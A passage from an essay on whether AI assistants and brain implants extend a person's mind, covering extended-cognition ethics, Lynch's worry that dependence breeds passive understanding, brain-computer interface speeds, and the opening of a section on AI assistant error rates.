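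Some of Adams and Aizawa's evidence is out of date. To show that brains process information in a way gadgets can't, they contrasted the brain with DVD players, personal computers and mobile phones, and gave language and face recognition as examples of things only the brain could do. Maria's phone does both. They could answer that it does them differently, and that the model's words still get their meaning from the people who wrote its training text. They could also argue that a model that really does think, unlike a simple notebook, looks less like part of Maria and more like a second thinker who works for her, as a secretary would.

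Clark responds to both marks. In a passage quoted in *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010), he complains that it makes almost no sense to ask whether a pencil, or a single neuron, is cognitive by itself. He thinks the sensible question is whether the whole system thinks, and which parts it includes. On borrowed meaning, he imagines Martians who store pictures of printed pages in their heads and read them later. We would call that memory, although the print gets its meaning from convention. On regularities, he suspects that processes inside the brain differ from one another as much as they differ from the use of a notebook, and he notes that geochemistry flourishes although geology and chemistry have different methods. In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, he attributes much of the dispute to misunderstanding.

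A later group of philosophers avoids the comparison with memory. They think a notebook matters because it does what memory can't, such as keeping a list unchanged for years. In their view, a mind extends when inner and outer parts work together on something neither could do alone. *Extended cognition and constitution* argues that this approach, which looks at how people skilfully handle their tools, can escape the fallacy.

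The objection defeats arguments from closeness alone, which popular claims that phones are part of us often rely on. It is weaker against Otto's case, which rests on what his notebook does for him. The dispute there is whether something that does the job of a belief is therefore a belief. Clark and Chalmers concede that ordinary usage may be against them, but argue that we should use "belief" more broadly because doing so would explain more. A reader can reject that recommendation without being wrong about any fact of Otto's case.

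### Why a brain link would change little

On this view, advocates of a direct link to the brain overrate the importance of where a computation happens. If the Tetris button and the implant are on a par, moving a computation inside the head doesn't turn it into thinking. Speed, Musk's main concern, doesn't settle the matter either. Clark and Chalmers imagine Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. She is slower than Inga to recall that the museum is on 53rd Street, but she still believes it. It also doesn't matter that Otto has to use his eyes, because the Terminator in the film sees his memories displayed in front of him and they are still memories.

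A link could make the assistant easier to reach and harder to leave at home, but Maria's phone already does fairly well on both counts. The link wouldn't help with past endorsement, since the roof recommendation would still be new to her. It also wouldn't make the answers more trustworthy. Clark accepted the implant and excluded mobile Google because of trust, not because of where the hardware was. If answers from the cloud felt to Maria just like her own memories, she would probably stop checking them, and the assistant would then meet the trust condition for a bad reason.

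None of this refutes Kurzweil or Musk, who want people to be able to do more. Whether Maria's mind has already spread into her phone doesn't determine how much a faster connection would let her do.

### Assault, access and blame

Clark and Chalmers end by suggesting that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Chalmers has since been more definite. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* quotes him as saying that, if the thesis is right, stealing his smartphone is "more akin to assault" than to theft.

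Carter and Palermos, in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, turned this into an argument with two premises. The first is that intentionally harming a part of a person responsible for her mental faculties counts as personal assault. The second is that an external object can be such a part if she has integrated it properly. So deliberately wrecking an integrated device can be assault. In their example, a hacker's malware ruins two laptops. One is new, and the owner of the other has spent two years arranging its folders, shortcuts and settings around the way he works. On their account, only the second owner is the victim of an assault.

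Integration here means that the person and the device keep affecting each other through feedback during the task, so that their contributions can't be neatly separated. Phone numbers on a SIM card and a shopping list fail this test because the owner only reads them. The test makes even Otto's notebook look doubtful, and it reverses the results for Maria. Her calendar, which did best on the four conditions, fails, while the letter that she and the assistant revise together probably passes. Two leading versions of the idea therefore conflict over whether her use of the calendar or her work on the letter is part of her mind, and a court would need to know which one is.

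Carter and Palermos's most persuasive case is the artist Neil Harbisson, who has seen only in shades of grey since birth. A device attached to his skull turns colours into sounds, and the UK passport agency let him wear it in his passport photograph. In 2012 police officers at a demonstration thought he was filming them and tried to pull it off. Carter and Palermos say that if the officers had scrambled his colours, it would be odd to call it damage to property. Most people would agree, but the device is fixed in bone and works as a sense, so the example gives little support to the claim that a laptop is part of its owner's mind. They also point to *Riley v. California*, a 2014 ruling in which the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the warrantless search of an arrested man's phone. Chief Justice Roberts remarked that a visitor from Mars might take phones for "an important feature of human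 anatomy". But the ruling protects privacy, and a judge can think that a phone reveals too much about its owner without thinking that it is part of him.

The obvious objection is that devices are easy to replace, especially when the cloud keeps a copy of their contents. Carter and Palermos answer that if bionic arms worked as well as real ones, nobody would treat an attack on someone's bionic arm as mere property damage. They concede that backups make losing today's hardware less serious, but this shifts their concern to the cloud, where an attack on someone's account and backups destroys the data a new phone would need. They expect that the companies holding these accounts will owe users more than they do now. Their argument requires intent to harm, so it would cover a hacker but usually not a provider that retires an old model to save money. They claim only that the idea deserves serious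 consideration. In *Review of Cyborg Rights*, on Palermos's later book, Capriati (2026) warns that rethinking mental privacy and personal integrity along these lines could blur distinctions that ought to be kept.

The philosopher Richard Heersmink treats the integration of a person with an artefact as a matter of degree, so he doesn't have to say exactly where the person ends. On his view, the more closely an artefact is integrated with its user, the greater its moral status. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) builds on him to argue that anyone who disrupts an AI system while a person is reasoning with it should have a justification proportionate to what the disruption cuts off, even if the system only supports that person's thinking. This standard is easier to apply than a charge of assault. A provider could withdraw a weather app with little justification, but would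 need a stronger one to withdraw an assistant that Maria has worked with for a year.

The same work holds that users are often best placed to tell whether such a relationship extends their thinking or harms them. They do know things that an institution doesn't. But someone whose skill has faded may be the last to notice, and a company could cite her attachment to argue against any safety limit on its product.

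Treating the assistant as part of Maria's mind also affects who is to blame for its mistakes. Suppose its letter wrongly accuses the tenant of breaking his lease, and she sends it unread. If the assistant is a tool, she was careless, and the provider may share the blame for a faulty product. If it is part of her mind, the false accusation is her own mistake, and blaming the AI excuses her no more than blaming her memory would excuse a misremembered date. But we do excuse people when someone has tampered with their brains. If the provider had changed the model the night before without telling her, the case would be more like that of the surgeon who interfered with Inga, and the blame would move towards the company.

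Clowes's *The ethics of the extended mind* discusses agency, mental privacy and manipulation. For Maria, manipulation is the issue that would change most if the assistant counted as part of her mind. When a roofer pays to come top of the assistant's comparison, that is ordinary advertising if she only consults the assistant, but if the assistant is part of how she thinks, the roofer has paid to influence her reasoning from the inside.

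## The case that dependence makes people passive

The philosopher Michael Lynch opens *The Internet of Us* (2016) by imagining a society that has built the link Kurzweil wants. People have miniature smartphones wired into their brains and get answers just by thinking of questions. After some generations they have forgotten how to find things out by observation, inquiry and reasoning. Then an environmental disaster destroys much of the communications grid overnight, and every implant crashes. In *After the Fact*, her New Yorker review of the book, Jill Lepore reports that Lynch compares this to the whole world suddenly going blind.

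Lynch calls the implant neuromedia. He had already described it in *Neuromedia, extended knowledge and understanding* (2014), where he asked whether knowing is something people do or something they can hand over to instruments. He isn't against such devices. In an interview with Abbany (2016), *How the 'internet of us' is failing us*, he said that neuromedia would be convenient and would help people coordinate in art and medicine, though also in war.

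The comparison with blindness does not show that dependence makes people passive. Everyone depends on their eyes and would be helpless without them, but nobody thinks sight makes people passive. The crash shows that dependence is dangerous when the thing people depend on can fail. To show that it also makes them passive, Lynch needs an argument about the years before the crash, when the implants work and every answer is true.

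### Receiving an answer and understanding it

Lynch's argument rests on a distinction between kinds of knowledge. In *Understanding and Coming to Understand*, he asks how someone might know the way to Larissa. She might look it up on her phone or remember the route from last year. She might also be able to explain why some roads that look good on the map are impossible in practice. Lynch says she knows the way in all of these cases but understands it only if she can give the explanation.

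For Lynch, understanding something means grasping what depends on what. A driver understands her car if she sees that it won't move without the battery, and that the battery won't charge without the alternator. Knowing that two things always go together isn't enough. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, even if the holy things are exactly the things the gods love, we still don't know whether the gods love them because they are holy. Someone who grasps the dependence can explain it and work out what would happen if the facts were different, so she also knows what to ask next.

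Lynch adds that a person who understands something must have grasped the connections herself. He calls this a creative act even when others have had the same insight before. A child who sees for the first time why 0.150 is smaller than 0.5 has combined ideas in a way that is new to her. Her teacher can give her the facts and even the explanation, but can't make the connection for her. Lynch concludes that nobody can outsource understanding.

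Part of this conclusion comes from his definition. If an implant instantly gave Maria a roofer's ability to explain and predict how roofs fail, Lynch would have to say that she didn't understand roofs, because she never came to understand them. Many people would find that odd. But no such implant exists, and Martins and colleagues themselves doubt that injecting facts would produce understanding. In practice, the argument needs only the weaker claim that people must work things out to gain these abilities.

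Active information processing means searching, comparing and working out an answer oneself, and passive processing means receiving a finished one. Turner's *Neuromedia, Cognitive Offloading, and Intellectual Perseverance* (2022) lists the kinds of mental action involved, such as questioning, inferring, recalling and doubting. These happen in the mind, so being busy with a device doesn't count. Maria could send the assistant twenty messages about the roof and do none of the comparing. Inquiry also includes decisions that a finished answer hides. Cardiff University's *Online illusions of understanding* mentions choosing a way to answer the question, judging the quality of the evidence and deciding when to stop. If Maria reads the three quotes herself, she may notice that one leaves out the scaffolding and know to ask about it next time.

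### The argument

Turner argues that heavy offloading can stop people from forming intellectual virtues, which are good habits of thought such as open-mindedness and perseverance. He says people acquire these habits only through sustained mental effort, and heavy offloading reduces that effort.

1. A person comes to understand something only by working out for herself how its parts depend on one another.
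2. She keeps the ability to do this, and the inclination, only by doing it often.
3. An assistant that is always at hand and can take on almost any mental task removes most of the occasions on which she had to do it.
4. She won't replace most of those occasions with others of her own choosing.
5. So if she depends on such an assistant, she will come to understand less and inquire less, even if all its answers are true.

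The argument doesn't depend on the assistant making errors, so a more accurate assistant wouldn't solve the problem. It may even make things worse by giving Maria less reason to look at the quotes. Premise 3 depends on how often she uses the assistant and for how many kinds of task, which are Turner's two measures of excessive offloading. Maria's assistant scores high on both, while a calculator scores low.

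Premise 4 is the most open to doubt. University of Cape Town's *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025) supports it by arguing that polished answers discourage questions and that interfaces that hide their sources make critical thought harder. This explains why people might not question answers, but doesn't show how many don't. In a passage reproduced in Goodreads' *The Internet of Us Quotes*, Lynch suggests only as a hypothesis that information technology expands one way of knowing while impeding others.

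### Abilities, grounds and habits

People who worry about passivity often treat three different losses as one. Maria could lose her ability to compare quotes, her grounds for believing that one quote is the best, or her habit of looking into such things. She could lose any one of these and keep the others, and different evidence is relevant to each.

A loss of ability would show up in A[∅], her performance without the assistant. Researchers would need to compare it before and after long use, and with that of people who hadn't used an assistant. A poor score after a single session shows only that she didn't learn something, not that she lost a skill she had. Studies that followed drivers over years and linked GPS use to a decline in spatial memory come closer to showing such a loss.

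A person loses her grounds for a belief if all she can offer for it is that the assistant said so, though her skills may be intact and the belief may be true. To test for this, researchers could ask people why they believe something, present a good objection, and see whether they can answer it or change their minds. They could also check whether people know where their beliefs came from. Cardiff University's *What is Google Doing to Us?* describes nine experiments by Fisher and colleagues in which people who had searched online for explanations rated themselves better able to answer questions on an unrelated topic. Further experiments traced this to a mistake about where their knowledge came from and ruled out general overconfidence. Because the experiments measured what people thought of their own knowledge, they show that searchers misjudge their grounds but don't show that those grounds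 are poor.

The habit of inquiry is the hardest to measure, because everyone has to inquire during an exam. Researchers would have to observe people when nothing is required of them and record whether they open the sources, whether they ask follow-up questions, and how long they work on a problem before asking for the answer. An experiment that gives some people AI summaries and others a web search shows how much effort people make with each format that day, but a lasting habit would take months to change. Comparing heavy users with light users has a different flaw, since people who never liked working things out may be the most eager to use assistants.

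### Replies to the argument

Plato made much the same complaint about writing more than 2,300 years ago. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells how the god Theuth offers writing to the Egyptian king Thamus as an aid to memory. Thamus answers that it will make people forgetful, because they will rely on marks outside themselves, and that they will seem wise while knowing little. He was partly right, since few people today can recite a long epic, as trained performers once did. But he missed that writing lets people compare arguments side by side and build on the work of strangers. The example shows that a loss of ability can be worth accepting. It does not show that such fears are groundless, as defenders of AI often claim, or that every such trade is good.

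A stronger reply is that people already depend on testimony for much of what they know. Maria has never tested the strength of slate, and she knows her own date of birth only because others told her. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig pointed to a physics paper with 99 authors, on an experiment that no one person could have done. Modern physics depends on people relying on each other's thinking, so doing so cannot in itself be a failing. Lynch accepts much of this. The blog post *Michael Patrick Lynch* (2016) quotes an essay in which he says that "Google-knowing", his term for knowledge gained online, is itself knowledge by testimony. He asks only that people be able to tell which sources are reliable, recognise evidence, and use it when someone challenges them.

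The reply works best against the claim that people lose the grounds for their beliefs, because a reliable source is a good reason for a belief even if the believer can't reconstruct the reasoning. But Maria has particular reasons to trust a surveyor, since she can look up his qualifications and past jobs and hold him responsible for bad advice. She knows much less about why the assistant ranked the quotes as it did, and if it was wrong, she would have to complain to a company that never looked at her roof.

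Dividing intellectual labour also means that not everyone has to understand everything. In *Silicon Valley's Mythology of Human Amplification*, published in The Third Hemisphere, Tim Requarth recounts a study of Inuit hunters in Igloolik, in the Canadian Arctic, who adopted GPS in the mid-1990s. During a search for an overdue traveller in a blizzard, an elder realised that the GPS was leading the party towards pressure ridges and dangerous ice, so he took over and steered by the wind and the snowdrifts. The GPS was working and had the right destination, but the elder knew why the direct route was dangerous. One person who understood the ice was enough for the whole party. But the community had such people because elders used to wake children early and send them out to report on the wind and sky. If every child relies on GPS instead, a later search party may have nobody who can take over.

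The reply about freed effort is an objection to premise 4. The blogger Andy Masley argues that people who worry about outsourced thinking wrongly assume there is a fixed amount of thinking to do, when thinking often leads to more things to think about. Turner agrees that responsible offloading may let people persevere with goals they value more. Maria no longer has to add up figures, so she could use that effort to find out why the roof keeps leaking.

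*Outsourcing thinking*, a January 2026 blog post answering Masley, grants that the amount of thinking isn't fixed but argues that what people think about matters. The blogger, who once studied piano, found that good jazz improvisers get their ideas by learning existing tunes by heart. Similarly, a researcher who hands all the project administration to a chatbot gains time but loses some of the basis for deciding where the project should go. Reading dull quotes may also be how Maria learns enough about roofs to ask the interesting question. Neither blogger measures any of this, and both could be right about different tasks. Requarth adds that people spend freed time on whatever they have incentives to do, so if Maria saves an hour on quotes, she may just end up managing another block of flats.

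Turner discusses another reply, from the philosopher Adam Carter. Someone has to choose, direct and check the tools, and people can't pass all of that work to further tools. Turner answers that this work is trivial compared with what people offload, and he contrasts learning to use the internet with gathering all its information unaided. That comparison is unfair, because nobody ever gathered all that information unaided. Maria, for example, would otherwise have spent a lunch break reading three quotes, and checking the recommendation properly might take nearly as long. Turner's stronger argument is that more capable devices take over the checking and directing too.

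Readers of Clark and Chalmers might say that if the assistant is part of Maria's mind, she hasn't handed anything over. Turner replies that a device could extend her thinking and still weaken her character, including her willingness to keep working on a hard problem.

Finally, some tasks are worth doing only for their results. Maria wants to get to the boiler on time and doesn't need to understand traffic. Masley himself lists exceptions, including tasks that build knowledge a person will need later, tasks that express care for someone, and experiences that are valuable in themselves. *Outsourcing thinking* accepts his list but applies it to more of life, even planning a holiday. The University of Cape Town gives the example of writing a message to a colleague who has been hurtful. Finding the words means imagining how the other person will hear them, so someone who hands this over loses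 practice in empathy. Maria's letter to the angry tenant is similar, though she may learn little from writing her tenth in a month.

### When the reasoning goes too

In 2016, Lynch wrote mainly about search engines, which left most of the comparing to the reader. He told Abbany that lists of facts don't provide "the hows and the whys", and that understanding means connecting the dots. AI assistants now connect the dots too, so an assistant that compares the roof quotes takes over the work that, according to premise 1, produces understanding.

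In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates also complains that a written text can't answer questions and only repeats the same words. An assistant can answer, so a curious user can keep asking until she understands, and this may be the best reply to the whole argument. But an incurious user can now collect reasons as easily as conclusions. If the owners ask Maria why she prefers the second roofer, she can recite the assistant's reasons without grasping any of them, so asking "why" is a poor test of understanding. Lynch's account suggests that changing the facts is a better test. Suppose the owners plan to demolish the building in ten years. If Maria grasps how the price of a roof relates to its lifespan, she can see that a cheaper one may now make more sense, but if she has only received the reasons, she has to ask the assistant again.

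A computer can check that a mathematical proof is correct before any person understands why the theorem holds. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, says that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding. On that view, a correct proof that nobody understands does not achieve the field's primary goal, although an engineer who needs only the theorem loses nothing.

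Turner expects neuromedia to worsen a problem that phones have already created, because the easier a device is to use, the more people will offload to it. He quotes the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, who defines neuromedia as technology so well integrated that its user often can't tell it from her own thinking. Maria knows when she has asked her phone a question, but with the implant she might be unable to tell her own judgements from those she had received, and so might not notice that she had stopped making her own.

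## How much a direct brain link would add

Lynch's neuromedia and Kurzweil's cloud link would both do far more for a person than a phone does. Kurzweil and Musk consider the phone too slow a channel between mind and machine. Engineers measure a channel's information rate in bits per second. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so ten bits can identify one of about a thousand equally likely possibilities. A faster channel helps only if the person can keep up, and several neuroscientists think the person is already the bottleneck.

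### What devices can read from the brain

Neuralink counts more than 30 participants so far. On 25 November 2026 it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved LINK, its first pivotal trial (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). A pivotal trial is the late-stage study a company relies on when it asks for permission to sell a device. Enrolment had opened by 1 December (John-Anyaehie, 2026, *Neuralink ALS Trial Opens to Test Brain Implant Control*). People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling voluntary movement, may be eligible. *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman) notes that the company hasn't said how many people will take part or how long the trial will run, and that the implant remains experimental. In September, Neuralink's *Clinical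 Trials* page also listed an active trial that decodes words and a planned one on vision.

Implants now move a cursor about as well as a hand does. In 2024 Neuralink reported that Arbaugh had reached 8.0 bits per second in a game of clicking squares in a grid. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people using an ordinary mouse reached between 4.8 and 6.4. The two tests count bits differently, so this doesn't prove that Arbaugh would beat a mouse user, but he is in the same range. The same people also tried Brainfingers, a headband that picks up electrical signals at the forehead without surgery, and reached only 0.32 to 0.47 bits per second, less than a tenth of their speed with a mouse.

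Clicking through a brain implant can also be faster than pressing with a finger. *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (2025) compared one implant user's brain-controlled clicks with finger presses by 20 people without paralysis. The implant user was faster in a simple reaction test and a braking test, presumably because the signal didn't have to travel down an arm, but was less accurate in the simple test.

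Speech decoding has improved the most. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Casey Harrell, who has ALS, has used a speech implant from the University of California, Davis, independently every day for two years. An earlier version of the study, posted in 2025, shows that the 99 per cent comes from tests in which Harrell tried to say words shown on a screen. In his own conversations, he marked about 92 per cent of sentences as at least mostly correct. He had used the system for more than 3,800 hours by then, at an average of 56 words a minute. In 2023 another team had decoded speech at 62 words a minute but got roughly one word in four wrong on a large vocabulary. Speech decoders have since become more accurate and reliable, but they still run at about a third of a comfortable speaking pace.

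These scores can overstate how well a system works. A decoder limited to 50 words has a word error rate of zero if it never confuses them, but someone who wants to say "scaffolding" can't. Jones (2026), in *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces*, proposes instead measuring how much information a decoder conveys about all the words a user might want. Choosing a vocabulary by this measure improved accuracy by up to 16.3 per cent in relative terms. Harrell's system has a vocabulary of 125,000 words, so this problem matters less for it than for systems with smaller vocabularies.

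Researchers can also decode text without surgery, but with far more errors. Levy, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity*, asked 35 healthy volunteers to memorise short sentences and type them while a machine recorded the magnetic fields around their heads. Their model got 29 per cent of characters wrong on average, ranging from 18 per cent for the best volunteer to 47 per cent for the worst. With ordinary scalp electrodes, the average was 65 per cent. The volunteers were moving their fingers on a keyboard throughout, so the method can't yet produce text faster than typing.

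Ultrasound, which Merge Labs and Aleph favour, also avoids pushing electrodes into the brain, but bone absorbs and bends sound waves. Aleph has imaged only blood vessels through an intact skull. The closest anyone has come to decoding a person's mental activity with ultrasound was in 2024, when researchers scanned a man through a plastic window that replaced part of his skull. They could tell with about 85 per cent accuracy whether he was playing a connect-the-dots game or resting. A yes-or-no judgement at that accuracy carries about 0.4 bits of information, and each one took seconds.

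### The ten-bit estimate

Harrell's 56 words a minute isn't much slower than a healthy person's output when both are measured in bits per second. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people think and act at about 10 bits per second, whatever they are doing.

An expert typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, so each character carries only about one bit. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits per second. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters, which shows that they rely on this predictability.

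In an interview for The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister said that neither the fingers nor the larynx is a tight bottleneck, whereas Musk thinks fingers are the problem. Meister based this on tasks he and Zheng found that separate perceiving from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means absorbing 65 bits. A record holder did this in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, and then needed only slightly longer to make the moves. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds absorbed 17.7 bits per second.

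The senses collect about a billion bits per second, and the brain discards all but about 10 of them. Nobody knows why it is so selective, or why people can follow only one train of thought at a time. If the estimate of 10 bits is right, people are mistaken when they feel that their inner life is much richer than anything they could say. Zheng and Meister call this the "Musk illusion". Someone who could do any of a thousand things in the next second feels as if she were doing them all, though she will do only one. Zheng and Meister predict that even through a direct link, Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and a telephone would be enough for that.

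The table lists the main rates. The text rates assume five characters a word and one bit a character, and the higher figure for reading also counts the spaces. Pointing tasks measure something different, so those rows are only roughly comparable with the rest.

| Channel | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Forehead headband, moving a pointer | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Implant decoding imagined handwriting, 90 characters a minute (2021) | 1.5 |
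| Harrell's speech implant, 56 words a minute | 4.7 |
| Mouse, moving a pointer | 4.8 to 6.4 |
| Neuralink cursor, Arbaugh's 2024 score | 8 |
| Expert typing, 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Speaking at a comfortable pace, 160 words a minute | 13 |
| Reading, 250 words a minute | 21 to 25 |
| Optic nerve, upper limit | 100 million |
| Proposed brain/cloud interface, raw data | 60 quadrillion (6 × 10¹⁶) |

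At 25 bits per second, someone would need about 76 million years to read what the proposed nanorobots would send in one second. The extra data could still be useful, because a decoder may need a great deal of raw data to recover a few bits of meaning. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle compares this to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read a number plate even though the number takes only a few bytes to send. More electrodes can therefore make a decoder more accurate even if the user never communicates any faster.

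Zheng and Meister's own figures also partly support Musk. Their "about 10" bits per second covers a range from 5 in laboratory reaction tests to between 28 and 45 for reading. People therefore read faster than they type, and typing on a phone with two thumbs is slower still. But speech already closes much of that gap, since reading is about twice as fast as talking in their table.

### Replies to the estimate

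*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a published objection from the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski. They accept the limit of 10 bits per second for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say involves most of the neurons in the nervous system. Angle calculates that describing someone's posture takes about 465 bits per second, even with only 14 major joints, ten positions for each, and ten updates a second. The limit of 10 bits per second is therefore the wrong one to design for when a paralysed person wants to walk in an exoskeleton and catch herself when she trips.

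The objection offers little to someone who wants to think faster. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. Other estimates of conscious processing reach 40 or 52 bits per second, which an old telephone modem could still carry. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist whom Zheng and Meister thank in their paper, told Scientific American that neural engineering may never be able to overcome the limit.

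Zador's "may" is warranted because every measurement so far has involved a person with an ordinary body doing an ordinary task. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) leaves open whether the brain also carries a faster underlying stream of plans or meanings that an implant might one day tap, but he doubts that it runs thousands of times faster. Brains evolved to control bodies, and the timing of brain rhythms has stayed much the same across mammals even as brain volume grew several thousandfold, perhaps because muscles work at similar speeds in all of them.

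Jiang also points out that a signal from the brain isn't yet something the person has said. While Maria works out how to answer the angry tenant, the word "idiot" may well cross her mind. A good enough decoder would pick it up, along with words she is reading and sentences she has considered and dropped. Only Maria can decide which of these count as her message. Stanford researchers faced this problem in 2025 when they decoded sentences that paralysed volunteers only imagined saying, with up to 74 per cent accuracy. They had the system ignore inner speech until the user thought of a password. A password controls when the system listens, but Maria would still have to check what it was about to send. The more unspoken thought a device decodes, the more time its user spends approving its guesses.

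Angle runs Paradromics, which makes implants, so he has a stake in high-capacity devices. He grants that, judged only by task speed, present implants are good enough for a person to live using a robot and a chat window, but he argues that people want more than completed tasks. He imagines a carnival game in which the player throws a ball into the left hoop if a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop if it shows a dog. The decision takes only one bit of information, so a paralysed player could tell a robot "left" and let it throw, but she would miss the fun of the game. This is a good reason to build better prostheses, but it is not evidence that a fast link would make anyone think better.

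The estimate of 10 bits per second covers what passes between a person and the outside world, but Kurzweil wants the cloud to do some of the thinking, as extra neocortex. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the brain. If each carries around 10 bits per second, as Zheng and Meister estimate for a cortical neuron, the total is about two billion bits per second. A cloud that worked as a third hemisphere might need a connection on that scale, whereas Neuralink's implant has about a thousand electrodes. The two halves of a brain develop together, so nobody knows whether an adult brain could learn to use such an addition. The estimate therefore refutes Musk's argument about slow fingers much more directly than Kurzweil's about the size of the skull, but Kurzweil's depends on a device for which there is no evidence.

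### Writing into the brain

Reading signals out of the brain is easier than sending useful information in. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a healthy person has little to gain from a faster input channel. The retina already sends nearly 10 million bits per second to the brain, and a large area of cortex specialises in interpreting them. More data would not help unless the rest of the brain could interpret it faster, and upgrading all the parts involved would amount to building an artificial mind. A second problem is that each brain develops its own way of representing an idea such as a roof, so a device can't simply copy a roofer's knowledge into Maria's brain. Language avoids this problem because Maria's brain translates the words into its own representations as she reads.

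Visual prostheses show what a direct link can do and how limited it still is. For years they did badly. Zheng and Meister wrote in 2024 that everyone who had received a retinal implant was still legally blind, and suggested having a computer describe the scene aloud instead. A 2025 trial of the PRIMA implant had better results. PRIMA is a chip two millimetres across with 378 light-sensitive pixels, which surgeons place under the retina of people who have lost their central vision to macular degeneration. Glasses with a camera project an infrared image onto the chip, which stimulates the remaining cells. Of the 32 people who completed a year, 26 could see meaningfully better on an eye chart, and most used the device at home to read letters or words.

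PRIMA sends signals to an early stage of a pathway that still works, so the patient's own brain interprets them. Implants in the visual cortex skip more of that pathway. Typically each electrode produces a spot of light, and the user has to make sense of the pattern. So far, Neuralink has publicised a vision implant in a blind cat, and its human trial had not begun as of September. Angle agrees with Zheng and Meister that spoken descriptions are more useful to blind people today than a hundred flashes of light, but he expects people who remember their children's faces will still want to see them.

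Memory prostheses come closer to what Kurzweil has in mind. In the best-known experiment, published in 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues worked with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms new memories. The patients saw an image and, after a short delay, had to pick it out from several others. The team recorded how neurons fired on the trials each patient got right, and built a model that predicted the output of one part of the hippocampus from the activity of the part that sends it signals. They stimulated the output region with the predicted pattern while the patient looked at new images, and performance improved by about 37 per cent over the patient's baseline. In a second test, patients had to recognise photographs up to 75 minutes later, and performance improved by about 35 per cent.

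These are large effects for a small early study, but the stimulation helped patients' brains store images they had seen rather than uploading new information. A 2024 follow-up derived a fixed stimulation pattern for each of five categories of image, such as animals or tools, and tested the patterns on 14 patients. They changed memory in about 22 per cent of the combinations of patient and category, and improvements outnumbered declines by nearly two to one. Among patients with poor memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, the share was about 38 per cent, and improvements outnumbered declines by more than four to one. Even a pattern that worked perfectly would convey only which of the five categories an image belonged to, which is a little over two bits of information and much less than the address of Otto's museum requires.

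Martins and colleagues thought manual skills such as playing the piano might be easier to implant than understanding. Jiang argues that skills are especially hard to implant, because a pianist's ability depends on the shape and strength of her hands, how her muscles respond, and the corrections she makes as she listens, as well as on her cortex. If a device copied the activity of her motor cortex into another person, the pattern would be wrong for that person's fingers. Jiang accepts that stimulation could speed up practice, and reports that touch signals sent into the brain have already improved people's control of a robotic arm. He sets aside whether anyone could write facts directly into memory.

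In principle, the brain has plenty of room for facts written in by a device. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who memorised 10 bits every second for a hundred years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. Their upper limit for what the brain's synapses could hold is about 50 terabytes, more than ten thousand times as much. This suggests that people don't run out of space, at least for memories, and that a device able to write facts in quickly would be worth having. But no one knows which synapses to change to make someone know a price, let alone how to change them without disturbing the rest.

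### Who would gain

For now, a brain link adds most for people who can neither speak clearly nor use their hands. Harrell holds a full-time job through his implant, and going from a few words a minute to 56 matters far more than going from 56 to 160. People who are paralysed but can still talk gain less, because they can dictate to a computer or give a robot spoken orders. Zheng and Meister think most paralysed patients should do this. Angle objects that many of them want to move the arm themselves, and a spoken command can't guide a hand round a glass. On Neuralink's page, Arbaugh, who can talk, says the implant helped him find work.

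A healthy user can already type and speak, which limits how much time a brain link could save. Suppose Maria types a 20-word question about the roof at 40 words a minute, which takes 30 seconds, and reads a 300-word answer at 250 words a minute, which takes 72. Dictating the question at 160 words a minute would take under 8 seconds. A perfect implant that sent the question instantly would cut her total time by 30 per cent compared with typing, but by only about 9 per cent compared with dictating. It would also let her ask silently in a meeting, which AlterEgo tries to do without surgery. These are useful conveniences, but few people would have skull surgery to get them.

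The 72 seconds of reading are harder to cut, because she has to understand the answer. If Bostrom is right, a link that put the words into her head could not help her weigh a guarantee against a price any faster. The assistant can already save most of that time without an implant by sending her 30 words instead of 300, but then it decides what she doesn't need to see.

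## Whether people can tell when the system is wrong

A 30-word answer saves Maria time only if she can rely on it or notice when she can't. It might mislead her because the system made a mistake, because someone set it up to steer her towards a view, or because an attacker altered its memory. Her chances of noticing differ in each case.

### How often assistants are wrong

Leading models now get most easy questions right, but it is hard to predict which ones they will get wrong. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the team put each one to 18 models six times. The best five models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, but their calculated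 chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each averaged 86 per cent. The team kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so everyday accuracy may be higher.

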